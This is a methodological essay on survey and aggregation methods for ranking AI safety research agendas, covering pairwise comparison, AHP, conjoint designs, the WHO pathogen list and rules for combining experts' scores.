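Six agendas form 20 groups of three. A group is a cycle if the expert prefers the first agenda to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The number of cycles is 20 minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the six agendas, where w is the number of comparisons an agenda wins. If Ana's agendas have 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 19, so she has one cycle. Someone who answered at random would have five on average, and the maximum is eight.

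One cycle among agendas of similar value is no reason to distrust an expert. A count near five suggests guessing, or an expert who can't tell the agendas apart. If many experts have the same cycle, noise is an unlikely cause, and the organisers should ask about importance and tractability separately. (A panel's majority votes can also form a cycle when no member has one, which is a problem for aggregation.)

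Cycles are hard to detect on long lists. Forty agendas form 9,880 groups of three, but an expert who judges 30 random pairs will, on average, judge all three pairs in only about 0.5 of those groups. To check consistency, the organisers would have to deliberately include all three pairs from some groups or ask a few questions twice.

### Which pairs to ask about

Six agendas form only 15 pairs, so every expert can judge them all. With 40 agendas and 780 pairs, each expert can judge only a sample. The sample must link every agenda to every other through a chain of comparisons. If experts compare 20 agendas only with each other, and the other 20 only with each other, nobody can tell how the two halves compare. A single chain of 39 comparisons would be enough to connect 40 agendas, but one wrong answer in the middle would misplace half the list.

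The usual solution is to draw pairs at random while ensuring that every agenda appears about equally often. Most evidence on how many pairs this takes comes from education, where examiners compare pupils' work in what is called comparative judgement. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) collected 101 datasets, about three quarters of them from education, and recommends at least 20 comparisons per item to reach 0.80. Since each comparison involves two items, 40 agendas would need at least 400 comparisons, or eight each for 50 experts.

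That is probably too few, because research agendas are harder to tell apart than pupils' essays. According to Kinnear and colleagues, scores from the Bradley-Terry model typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5. With a standard deviation of 2, an essay one standard deviation above the average beats an average essay 88% of the time. If one rater's reliability for agendas is 0.2, as in many studies of grant review, an agenda one standard deviation above the average beats an average agenda only 64% of the time. By a rough calculation, a reliability of 0.80 would then take about 55 comparisons per agenda, which is 1,100 in total or 22 per expert. Ratings would reach 0.80 with 640 answers if none of the error came from how raters use the scale, because a rating also records how strong an opinion is.

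Most reliability figures in this literature are for scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the scores that remains after subtracting the average squared standard error. According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, this statistic can be too high when raters hold different views of what is true, as safety researchers often do. Split-half reliability is a more direct test. In one dataset with nine novice judges, Kinnear and colleagues found a scale separation reliability of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of only 0.26. They recommend reporting the split-half figure when the items may be difficult to judge, as is the case with research agendas.

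### How often reviewers prefer the same work

A large study suggests that reviewers can tell research papers apart somewhat better than the calculation above assumes. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and paired papers within each conference. Two separate sets of reviewers preferred the same paper in 61.0% of cases. By the formula used earlier for TASTE, this corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.34. With that reliability, 30 comparisons per agenda would be enough to reach 0.80. Direct comparisons might be more reliable still, because different reviewers scored the two papers in each pair, as in much of TASTE. But conference submissions probably vary more in quality than agendas on a list that experts have already filtered.

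Bao and colleagues also applied a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons drawn from the same person's judgments. They used language models to write hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own recent papers, and 5,259 scientists provided usable ratings of the hypotheses' novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, much as Baig and colleagues derived their 92 pairs of proposals from scores. They then trained a language model to predict each hypothesis's value from its text, so that they could also estimate the value of hypotheses nobody had compared.

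On new pairs in biology and social science, such models predicted the scientist's preference 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and criterion. Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61% agreement between reviewers. This doesn't show that the models are better judges than a human colleague would be, because the reviewers judged whole papers and their agreement was also affected by differences in strictness, which don't affect one person's comparisons.

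Models trained only on novelty did no better than chance at predicting feasibility (41% to 49%), which is a reason to ask about agendas' importance and tractability separately. Pairs derived from one person's scores can never form a cycle, so survey organisers can't use them to check whether that person would be consistent when comparing agendas directly.

### Adaptive designs

An adaptive design chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, usually by matching items that seem close in quality. This avoids comparisons that provide little information, such as the best agenda against the worst, but it can make a ranking look much more reliable than it is. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which even random data produced reliabilities above 0.8.

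For example, suppose 40 agendas are equally good and experts choose between them by tossing a coin. After each agenda has been compared once, there are 20 winners and 20 losers. If all later comparisons are within these two groups, they can't correct the false gap between the groups. The Bradley-Terry model would estimate this gap as infinite, because the winners won every comparison between the groups. Real systems mix the groups more, which shrinks the false gap but may not remove it.

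The difference also appears in real data. Among datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average scale separation reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. They say Bramley and Vitello's earlier demonstration of the problem led many researchers to avoid adaptive designs. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one software company made its pairing less adaptive and that the largest platform stopped work on its own adaptive system.

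A funder may still want extra comparisons between agendas near the funding cut-off, where a change in order affects who gets money. In that case, it should calculate reliability from a separate set of random pairs, ideally judged by other experts.

### "Ten times as valuable"

Even if evaluations beat monitoring in every comparison, the results don't show whether they are slightly better or ten times better. Experts can be asked directly for this ratio. Some grantmakers already think in ratios. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager describes considering a grant that costs several times as much as one barely worth funding, and asking whether it would do more good than several of those smaller grants.

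Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute ran two experiments with such questions in 2022. In the earlier one, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two pieces at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs by merge sort, which merges short sorted lists into longer ones. This takes at most 45 comparisons for 15 items, rather than the 105 needed to cover every pair, but the answers can't form a cycle, because the app never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones.

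The ratios could still contradict each other. One researcher's answers implied that one work was 400 times (2 × 100 × 2) as valuable as another, but the same researcher gave a ratio of 33 when comparing the two directly. In another case, one set of comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000.

To reconcile such answers, Sempere took the geometric mean of the results from the different routes, which would be 115 if the only two results were 400 and 33. But the longer route combines three judgments, each with its own error. If all judgments are equally noisy on a logarithmic scale, the direct answer of 33 should get three times the weight, which lowers the estimate to 62. A reader of the post suggested a least-squares fit on that scale, which would apply this weighting automatically.

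The six researchers mostly agreed on the order of the works but not on the distances between them. The gap between the works a researcher rated most and least valuable ranged from 5.1 to 12.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ratio questions therefore give more influence to people whose answers span a wider range, a problem that simple choices avoid. In a geometric mean, the researcher with the widest range has about 2.5 times as much influence on the distances as the one with the narrowest. A wide range may be correct, since research can differ enormously in how many people read it and how important its subject is.

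In the other experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers estimated the value of nine grants after the fact. They followed these steps:

1. Each researcher read a briefing on the grants.
2. Most estimated the grants' relative values in two ways. One was the app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10". The other was a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
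3. They saw both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. They discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

The two 90% intervals that one researcher gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. The researcher's opinion can hardly have changed that much within an hour, so either the answers depended heavily on the method or the intervals were far too narrow. Sempere thinks many of the intervals were too narrow.

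After the discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed, but the test for this was weak because wide intervals overlap easily. For one grant, all six intervals overlapped, but they included 0.1 to 1,000 and −16 to 54, on a scale where the grants together were worth about 100. Sempere also notes that the researchers may have converged because of social pressure, and suggests having a separate group repeat the exercise.

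The experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of work for nine grants. For important decisions, Sempere recommends modelling how a grant would lead to results, step by step. An explicit model lets others see which number to dispute, but its answer can change a lot when the inputs change. In the post's own example, the estimate of how much an AI governance centre reduces existential risk rose from 0.081% to 0.52% when Sempere replaced single numbers with ranges and revised one of them.

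### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the best-known method based on ratio judgments, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in the 1970s. Experts judge how many times better one agenda is than another, for every pair of agendas on each criterion, and the analyst arranges these ratios in a table. If an expert judges agenda A to be twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, perfect consistency requires judging A to be six times as good as C, but real answers are rarely perfectly consistent. The analyst therefore calculates the table's principal eigenvector to find the weights that best represent the ratios, and accepts a consistency ratio below 0.10. The analyst then multiplies each agenda's weight on a criterion by the importance of that criterion and adds up the results.

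The main objection to the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is rank reversal, where adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose model-weight security is three times as important as agent monitoring, monitoring is four times as tractable as security, and the two criteria count equally. The original version of AHP scales the options' weights on each criterion to add up to 1, then averages them across the criteria, so monitoring ranks first with 0.525 to security's 0.475. If someone adds a second monitoring agenda identical to the first, security moves into first place with 0.356, and each monitoring agenda gets 0.322.

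| Agenda | Importance | Tractability | Score with two agendas | Score after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 1 | (0.75 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.475 | (0.60 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.356 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 4 | (0.25 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.525 | (0.20 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.322 |

Security now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of security or monitoring has changed. The copy takes a large share of the tractability weight, which had given monitoring most of its score.

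The first of Saaty's two replies, made in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, was that reversals can be legitimate because a new option can change how much a criterion should count, for example when scarcity matters. This argument has some merit, because a funder may value monitoring less if a similar agenda already exists. But how much less should depend on an estimate of what another dollar would achieve, and AHP's rescaling includes no such estimate.

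The other reply was to change the method. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) defends the "ideal mode", which divides each weight by the best option's weight instead of by the total. Monitoring then scores 0.67 and security 0.63, with or without the copy. This solves the problem of copies, but adding an agenda that becomes the best on some criterion can still reverse the order.

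Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found another kind of reversal, which can happen without adding an option. For a planned space station near the Moon, NASA had astronauts compare 20 possible features in pairs. The astronauts said only which feature was more important or that the two were equal, and NASA coded each preference as a ratio of 2. When Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the ranking for six of the features, trash removal ranked above a table for the crew with ratios of 2 or 3, but below it with ratios of 4 or more. The consistency ratio with NASA's coding was 0.08, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

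Mazurek and Calvo prove that using the geometric mean of each row instead of the eigenvector avoids this. It also gives the two features a tie at every ratio. If experts have only said which agenda they prefer, it is safer to use the Bradley-Terry model than to invent ratios. Standard AHP also requires experts to compare every pair on every criterion, which is practical for six agendas but not for 40.

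### Letting respondents add agendas

Adding agendas during a survey can be useful, and some methods allow it. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a website where people compare random pairs of ideas for as long as they like. They can also submit their own ideas, which later respondents compare with the rest. An idea's score is its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent.

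The New York City mayor's office used the site to collect ideas for a greener city. It started with 25 ideas, and over four months 1,436 people gave 31,893 answers and submitted 464 more ideas, of which the office accepted 244. Respondents contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas, and seven of the top ten in a similar OECD survey on education.

These results show that the original lists were missing popular ideas, but not that respondents' ideas were better on average. Respondents contributed 91% of the ideas on New York's final list and 81% of those on the OECD's, so chance alone would put about nine of their ideas in New York's top ten and eight in the OECD's. Salganik and Levy report that respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the original ones, and that so many reached the top because there were many of them and their scores varied more.

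Wording can also affect an idea's score. New York's winning idea was to protect drinking water by banning fracking near the city's water sources. The mayor's office would have written about protecting the water sources without mentioning fracking. A researcher who submits an agenda to a funder's survey could also describe it attractively, so the organisers should edit new entries into a common format and merge duplicates.

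A wiki survey would have given scores to the 16 directions that respondents to the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues said were missing. With only 50 experts, however, adding agendas soon leaves few comparisons for each. If each expert makes 30 comparisons, each agenda gets 75 in a list of 40, but fewer than 38 in a list of 80. Experts who answer early also never see the agendas that others add later. It would be better to collect suggestions for a week or two, close the list, and then start the comparisons.

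## Conjoint designs

In a conjoint design, experts choose between hypothetical agendas with different attributes. An analyst uses these choices to estimate how much weight experts give each attribute, and can then apply the weights to any agenda whose attributes are known. The methods described so far need new judgments for each new agenda because experts judge the agendas directly.

Conjoint analysis first became common in marketing. About 14,000 surveys a year now use it, according to *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026). Health economists call the version in which people choose between whole options a discrete choice experiment. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most common way to quantify the preferences of patients,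 the public and health professionals.

### One choice between two agendas

Suppose a survey asks experts which of these two agendas they would fund.

| Attribute | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if it succeeds (points out of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of success within two years | 10% | 40% |
| Cost | $20 million | $10 million |
| Researchers already working on it | 50 | 200 |

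The agendas have no names, which makes it harder for interpretability researchers to favor interpretability. Each expert might see ten such pairs with different values. The usual analysis assumes that experts pick the agenda with the higher utility *U*, where

*U* = *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × chance + *b*₃ × cost + *b*₄ × researchers + random error

The analyst looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose they are 0.03 per point of harm, 0.05 per percentage point of chance, −0.04 per million dollars and −0.002 per researcher. Without the error term, A's utility is 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.0 and B's is 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.4. The logistic formula used in the Bradley-Terry model then gives a 60% probability that an expert picks B.

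The ratio of the coefficients also gives the extra cost these experts would accept for a higher chance of success. One percentage point is worth 0.05 / 0.04 = $1.25 million, so they would pay $12.5 million more for an agenda that is ten points more likely to succeed.

But, as *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* points out, such coefficients don't directly show which attribute matters more overall. Costs can change an agenda's utility by only 0.4 if those on the list range from $10 million to $20 million, but by 7.6 if they range from $10 million to $200 million.

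Another problem is that the equation adds harm and chance together. An agenda with no chance of success would still get 2.4 points for addressing a problem as large as A's, even though it would avoid no harm. The analyst can include a term for harm multiplied by chance, or use the logarithms of both, but experts must make more choices for the analyst to estimate extra terms.

### Scoring the real agendas

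To rank real agendas, someone still has to score each one on each attribute. The organisers can estimate costs and count researchers, but experts disagree about harm and chance of success. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same coefficients, but Ana gives interpretability a 10% chance of success and Ben gives it 40%. Their utilities for interpretability then differ by 1.5, the same effect as a $37.5 million difference in cost.

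A conjoint design therefore separates differences in values from differences in factual expectations, though it doesn't remove disagreement. In TASTE, each kind of difference was the main cause of about a fifth of the disagreements. A funder could take factual expectations from specialists and either set the weights itself or ask a broader group to set them.

### How the World Health Organization ranked bacteria

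The closest working model is the World Health Organization's list of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which guides research on new drugs. The first list, which WHO (2017) announced in February 2017, sorted 12 families of bacteria into critical, high and medium priority. It used ten criteria, including mortality, how common the infections are and how easily doctors can treat them. Sati, Carrara and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024*, describe the update, which took four steps:

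1. An advisory group of 23 experts, selected from 120 applicants, settled on 24 types of resistant bacteria and eight criteria: mortality, incidence, non-fatal illness, ten-year trend in resistance, transmissibility, preventability, treatability and the supply of new drugs in development.
2. The team placed each type at a level on each criterion. For mortality, the levels ran from under 5% of infected patients dying to over 30%. The evidence included 23 surveillance systems and 91 treatment and prevention guidelines. On the last four criteria, the advisory group discussed the evidence and agreed on the levels.
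3. The organisers invited 100 experts, including the advisory group, to choose between paired descriptions. The answers of 79 set the weights.
4. Software combined weights and levels into a score from 0% to 100%. The top quarter became critical, the middle half high and the bottom quarter medium.

Treatability got the largest weight (21%), followed by mortality (16%). The scores ranged from 84% for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, to 28% for penicillin-resistant group B streptococci.

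Before publishing the list, the team merged related bacteria and gave each group the rank of its highest member. Three types that ranked first, fifth and twelfth became a single entry in first place. Doing the same with research agendas would favor fields that the organizers had split into many parts, because one highly ranked part would be enough to give the whole field a high rank.

### How PAPRIKA chooses its questions

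The experts' survey used PAPRIKA ("potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives"), a method that *A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings* introduced in 2008. PAPRIKA estimates how many points each level of each criterion is worth, and an option's score is the sum of the points for its levels.

The software asks about pairs of options that differ on two criteria, with everything else equal. It skips any pair in which one option is at least as good on every criterion. After each answer, it also removes all pairs whose order follows from the answers so far.

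Suppose each agenda has three attributes with two levels each: the harm it addresses (large or small), its chance of success (high or low) and its cost (low or high). There are eight possible agendas and 28 pairs, but in 19 of those pairs one agenda is at least as good as the other on every attribute. Ana says she would rather fund work on a large harm with a low chance of success than on a small harm with a high chance. She also prefers a high chance at a high cost to a low chance at a low cost.

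These two answers settle eight of the remaining nine pairs. Harm counts for more than chance and chance for more than cost, so harm also counts for more than cost. The only open question is whether a large harm outweighs a high chance and a low cost together. If Ana says no, the software can work out how she would order all eight agendas.

It then uses linear programming to find points that fit her answers, but more than one set will fit. Weights of 44% for harm, 33% for chance and 22% for cost reproduce her order, and so do 49%, 48% and 3%. More criteria and levels usually narrow the range. Still, a funder should not rely much on small differences between one expert's weights.

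PAPRIKA saves experts a great deal of work. The levels that Sati and colleagues define allow 234,375 possible types of bacteria, which form more than 27 billion pairs, but the median expert answered 43 questions. However, as with Sempere's sorting app, a mistaken answer can't produce a contradiction, and the software draws further conclusions from it. In the WHO survey, each expert therefore answered two of the questions twice.

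### How stable the bacteria ranking was

Of the 79 experts, 50 (63%) gave the same answers when two questions were repeated, 18 changed one answer and 11 changed both. About 75% of the repeated answers were therefore consistent. If all the experts had been equally consistent, about five would have changed both answers, so some were probably much less reliable than others.

Yet the rankings from different experts' weights correlated at 0.9. Part of this agreement is built in, because every ranking uses the same scores for each type of bacteria. If the eight criteria were unrelated, two experts who picked their weights at random would still produce rankings that correlated at about 0.6. So the experts did agree about the weights, but less than the 0.9 suggests.

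Sati and colleagues also recalculated the ranking by experts' region, profession, country income and consistency, and found no substantial changes. The weights did vary, though. Experts from low-income and lower-middle-income countries gave treatability a weight of 17% and incidence 14%, compared with 21% and 11% for all experts. If one type of bacteria had the top level on treatability and the bottom level on incidence, and another had the reverse, these differences could move the two up to seven points relative to each other. That would be enough to change the order in the middle of the list, where three types scored 71%, 70% and 69%.

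All of these tests varied who set the weights but kept the bacteria's scores fixed. Fixed scores are less of a problem for mortality, which researchers can measure, than they would be for an agenda's chance of success. A funder who copies this design should also recalculate the ranking with optimistic and pessimistic scores for each agenda.

Paul Hansen, one of the study's authors, has a commercial interest in the method. 1000minds' *What is the PAPRIKA method?* names Hansen and Franz Ombler as the inventors of PAPRIKA and founders of 1000minds, the company whose software ran the survey.

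### Discrete choice and best-worst scaling in health

Health technology assessment is the public appraisal of drugs, devices and treatments to decide what to fund. Researchers in this field have compared discrete choice with best-worst scaling, but mostly with the profile-case version, in which people see one option and pick its best and worst attributes. This differs from the version that ranks whole agendas.

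In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) asked 24 staff and students at an Australian university to voice their thoughts as they did a discrete choice task and a best-worst task. In the discrete choice task, participants chose which of two health interventions to fund, each described by seven attributes, including its main benefit, value for money and the patients' age. In the best-worst task, they saw one intervention and picked its most and least important attributes for a funding decision.

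Eighteen of the 24 participants preferred discrete choice, mainly because it let them compare complete interventions. With best-worst scaling, some found it hard to name a least important attribute when all seven seemed important, or when several seemed irrelevant. Those who preferred best-worst scaling found it less burdensome or less ethically uncomfortable, since they didn't have to reject one group of patients in favor of another.

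When the survey repeated a question, 22 participants gave the same answer in the discrete choice task, but only ten did in the best-worst task. This comparison is unfair to best-worst scaling. A discrete choice has two possible answers, so guessing would give the same one half the time. Picking the best and worst of seven attributes has 42 possible answers, and participants had to repeat both picks to count as consistent. If people repeated each pick 65% of the time, independently of the other, 42% would repeat both, which matches the observed rate.

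While thinking aloud during the discrete choice task, many participants weighed gains on some attributes against losses on others, as the utility equation assumes. They did this less in the best-worst task, where choosing an attribute doesn't mean giving up an intervention. However, one participant made discrete choices by counting how many attributes favored each intervention, so a small advantage counted as much as a large one.

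*A systematic review comparing the acceptability, validity and concordance* (Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves, 2017) searched seven databases and found only 12 studies that compared these methods in health. Nine of them compared discrete choice with the profile-case version of best-worst scaling. These studies are therefore a poor guide to whether a conjoint survey would rank agendas in the same order as the best-worst survey described earlier. A funder could find out by giving both surveys to the same experts and comparing the rankings.

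### Choices that change within minutes

Clayton and colleagues measured how often people repeat a conjoint choice. They reran eight published political science studies with 3,289 US respondents, who chose between options such as political candidates, climate agreements and housing developments. After five choices, respondents saw their first pair again with the left and right options swapped. On average, 77% made the same choice, ranging from 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 respondents in all of the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

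In another survey that respondents took twice, about a week apart, 87% to 97% gave the same answer to questions about a single policy or party, compared with 79.5% for conjoint choices between candidates. Choosing between options with several attributes seems to be harder, and the 75% consistency among the WHO's experts suggests that expertise doesn't remove the difficulty.

Suppose each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers to the same question then match unless exactly one of them is wrong, so

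share of matching answers = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If 75% of repeated answers match, the error rate τ is about 0.15. If the same formula applies to the WHO survey, about six of the median expert's 43 answers were wrong.

Random errors in people's choices make attributes look less influential than they are. An attribute's average effect is the change in the probability that people choose an option when that attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. Random errors multiply every average effect by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the probability of an error. With τ at 0.15, a real effect of 20 percentage points shows up as 14. Clayton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the estimated effect by 1 − 2τ.

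A funder comparing only the effects of different attributes may not need the correction, because all the effects shrink by the same factor. The correction matters when comparing groups. Suppose company staff and academics care equally about cost, with a true effect of 20 points, but company staff repeat 90% of their choices and academics 75%. The survey would show an effect of about 18 points for company staff and 14 for academics, and the funder might wrongly conclude that company staff care more about cost.

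Group results can be reliable even when individual answers aren't. Across the eight studies, the median correlation between the original and new effects was 0.9. Those samples were much larger than most expert panels, though.

### Ignored attributes and impossible options

Some experts may simplify the task by ignoring an attribute. If half the panel ignores the cost, the average cost coefficient in the example might shrink from −0.04 to about −0.02. One percentage point of chance would then seem to be worth $2.5 million instead of $1.25 million. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether these experts overlooked the cost or didn't care about it. Using fewer attributes and asking experts afterward which ones they considered would help.

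Combining attributes at random can also produce implausible options, such as a $1 million project with a 90% chance of preventing most model thefts. Experts may then answer carelessly or replace the stated chance with their own guess. The designer can exclude such combinations, but this changes what the averages mean.

Suppose experts care about an agenda's chance of success only when the harm it addresses is large, and in those cases raising the chance from 10% to 40% makes them 30 percentage points more likely to choose it. If half of the invented agendas address a large harm, the average effect is 15 points, and if 90% do, it is 27 points. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) therefore warns against making every value equally common without a good reason. A funder should use combinations that resemble the agendas it might support.

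### When the average hides the majority

An average effect can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows this with an example of five voters and four candidates.

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
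| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. But if every candidate faces every other candidate once, women win 16 of the 30 votes, and the average effect of being a man is −1/15. The other two voters' preference for women is stronger and outweighs the majority's preference for men, because those two rank both women above both men, while the majority uses gender only to choose between candidates of the same party.

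According to Imai, the defenders of the average effect (Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto) accept this result. They reply that the average effect measures how an attribute changes a candidate's share of the vote, as it was designed to. Imai concludes that the two sides disagree only about which quantity is more useful, and that this depends on the application.

The strength of a preference should usually count in funding decisions. Most experts might slightly prefer university projects to company projects, but not enough to give up a large reduction in harm. Still, a funder would want to know if a few experts with strong views had produced an average that most of the panel would reject. PAPRIKA makes this easy to check because it estimates separate weights for each expert. Ordinary conjoint surveys usually collect too few choices per person to do this.

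### Conjoint for forty agendas

No published conjoint study of AI safety research priorities appears to exist.

In the invented survey, 50 experts making ten choices each would give 500 choices, whether the list has 40 agendas or 400. If an attribute has two levels, the options differ on it in about half of the pairs. The share of those pairs in which experts choose the option with the better level would have a standard error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more because choices by the same expert tend to be similar. That is precise enough to tell important attributes from minor ones.

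But the 40 agendas also need scores. Even if the organisers supply the costs and the numbers of researchers, scoring harm and chance of success would take every expert as many answers as the rating survey, and experts would differ just as much in how they use the scales. The ten choices can therefore only supplement a rating survey. The funder would learn from them how experts trade off importance against tractability, which O'Brien and colleagues assumed when they multiplied the two.

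## Turning individual judgments into one ranking

Organisers need an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the experts' judgments into one ranking. The rule combines each agenda's scores across criteria and across experts. The method chosen for either step can change which agenda ranks first, even when the experts' answers stay the same.

### Multiplying ratings

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability. They numbered the five answer options from 1 to 5. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would have been just as natural, but it would have changed the order of two of the areas.

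| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product, answers numbered 1–5 | Product, answers numbered 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning in language models | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 |
| Evaluation methodology | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.39 | 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.05 |

Subtracting 1 from both ratings lowers the product by their sum minus 1. The first area's score falls by 7.50 points and the second's by 7.34, which reverses their order. The two areas are so close that neither order deserves much trust, but numbering also matters for agendas that are further apart. Suppose every expert considers one agenda vital but hopeless (5 and 1) and another mediocre on both criteria (2 and 2). The hopeless agenda ranks first with these ratings, by 5 to 4, but second after 1 is subtracted from each rating, by 0 to 1.

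Multiplying two criteria is justified when both are on ratio scales, where zero means none and twice the number means twice as much. The invented table at the start met this condition, multiplying the harm avoided if a problem is solved by the share of the problem that $10 million would solve to get the harm avoided per $10 million. Counting harm in lives instead of points would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. To get such numbers, a survey has to ask experts to estimate harm and progress rather than rate their agreement with a statement.

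The order in which scores are multiplied and averaged can also affect the ranking. Suppose Ana gives an agenda 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and Ben gives it 1 and 5. Both means are 3, so multiplying them gives 9, the same as for an agenda that both experts rate 3 on each criterion. But Ana and Ben both think funding the first agenda would achieve little, though for opposite reasons. Multiplying each expert's scores before averaging gives 5 for the first agenda and 9 for the second, which is closer to what they believe.

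Adding the criteria avoids the numbering problem, because shifting a scale up or down changes every agenda's sum equally. But a sum lets high importance make up for a complete lack of tractability. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. In the newborn-health survey that Yoshida and colleagues analysed, the middle half of the 205 research ideas spanned 23 points out of 100 on equity but only 15 on whether researchers could answer the question, so equity separated the ideas more even though the two criteria had the same weight.

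Cut-offs don't depend on the numbering either. If a funder requires an average of at least "agree" on both criteria, evaluation methodology passes and the area on reasoning fails, whether "agree" counts as 4 or as 3. The drawback is a sharp boundary, since an average of 3.9 fails and 4.0 passes when "agree" counts as 4.

### Dividing by effort

For their agenda on AI security, Gekker and colleagues scored 68 possible projects with this formula:

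cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Importance is on the converted scale from −10 to 100 described earlier. Two researchers counted the existing efforts large enough to make real progress on each project. The "+ 1" stands for the new project, so if three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the value.

That equal split is only a rough estimate of what another group would add, since a second team might contribute nothing or might finish what the first could not. Errors also matter more when the count is small, because overlooking the only existing effort on a project doubles that project's score.

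In practice, the denominator, which reflects effort and crowding, largely determines the ranking. A shared hub of AI security resources scored 8.75 on importance and 2.29 on cost-effectiveness, while permission frameworks for AI agents scored 46.00 and 0.03. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a denominator of about 4 for the hub and about 1,500 for the permission frameworks. The permission frameworks therefore scored about five times higher on importance but roughly 400 times higher on effort and crowding. This helps explain why the paper's top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness overlap so little.

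The printed lists share two entries, but they should share three. Protocols for auditing AI companies rank second on cost-effectiveness in the detailed scores, at 1.74, yet the printed top ten omits them and ends with background checks for staff, at 0.48. The omission is probably a mistake, since Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) names assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities.

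Another entry on both lists, on sharing information about incidents, is there because several projects were merged. Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies scored 46.75 on importance but 0.14 on cost-effectiveness, while protocols for reporting incidents scored 32.50 and 0.59. The merged entry seems to have made each list because of a different project, so a funder who picked it for appearing on both could end up with a project that scores well on only one measure.

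### Four rules, four winners

Combining the experts raises a separate problem. Suppose five experts score four of the six agendas from 0 to 10.

| Expert | Theory | Evaluations | Monitoring | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

An analyst could compare the mean scores or the medians. The Borda count uses only the order of each expert's scores and gives an agenda three points for every first place, two for every second and one for every third. In majority comparison, the analyst compares the agendas two at a time to find which one more experts prefer.

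| Rule | Theory | Evaluations | Monitoring | Interpretability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | Theory |
| Median score | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Evaluations |
| Borda count | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | Monitoring |
| Majority contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Interpretability |

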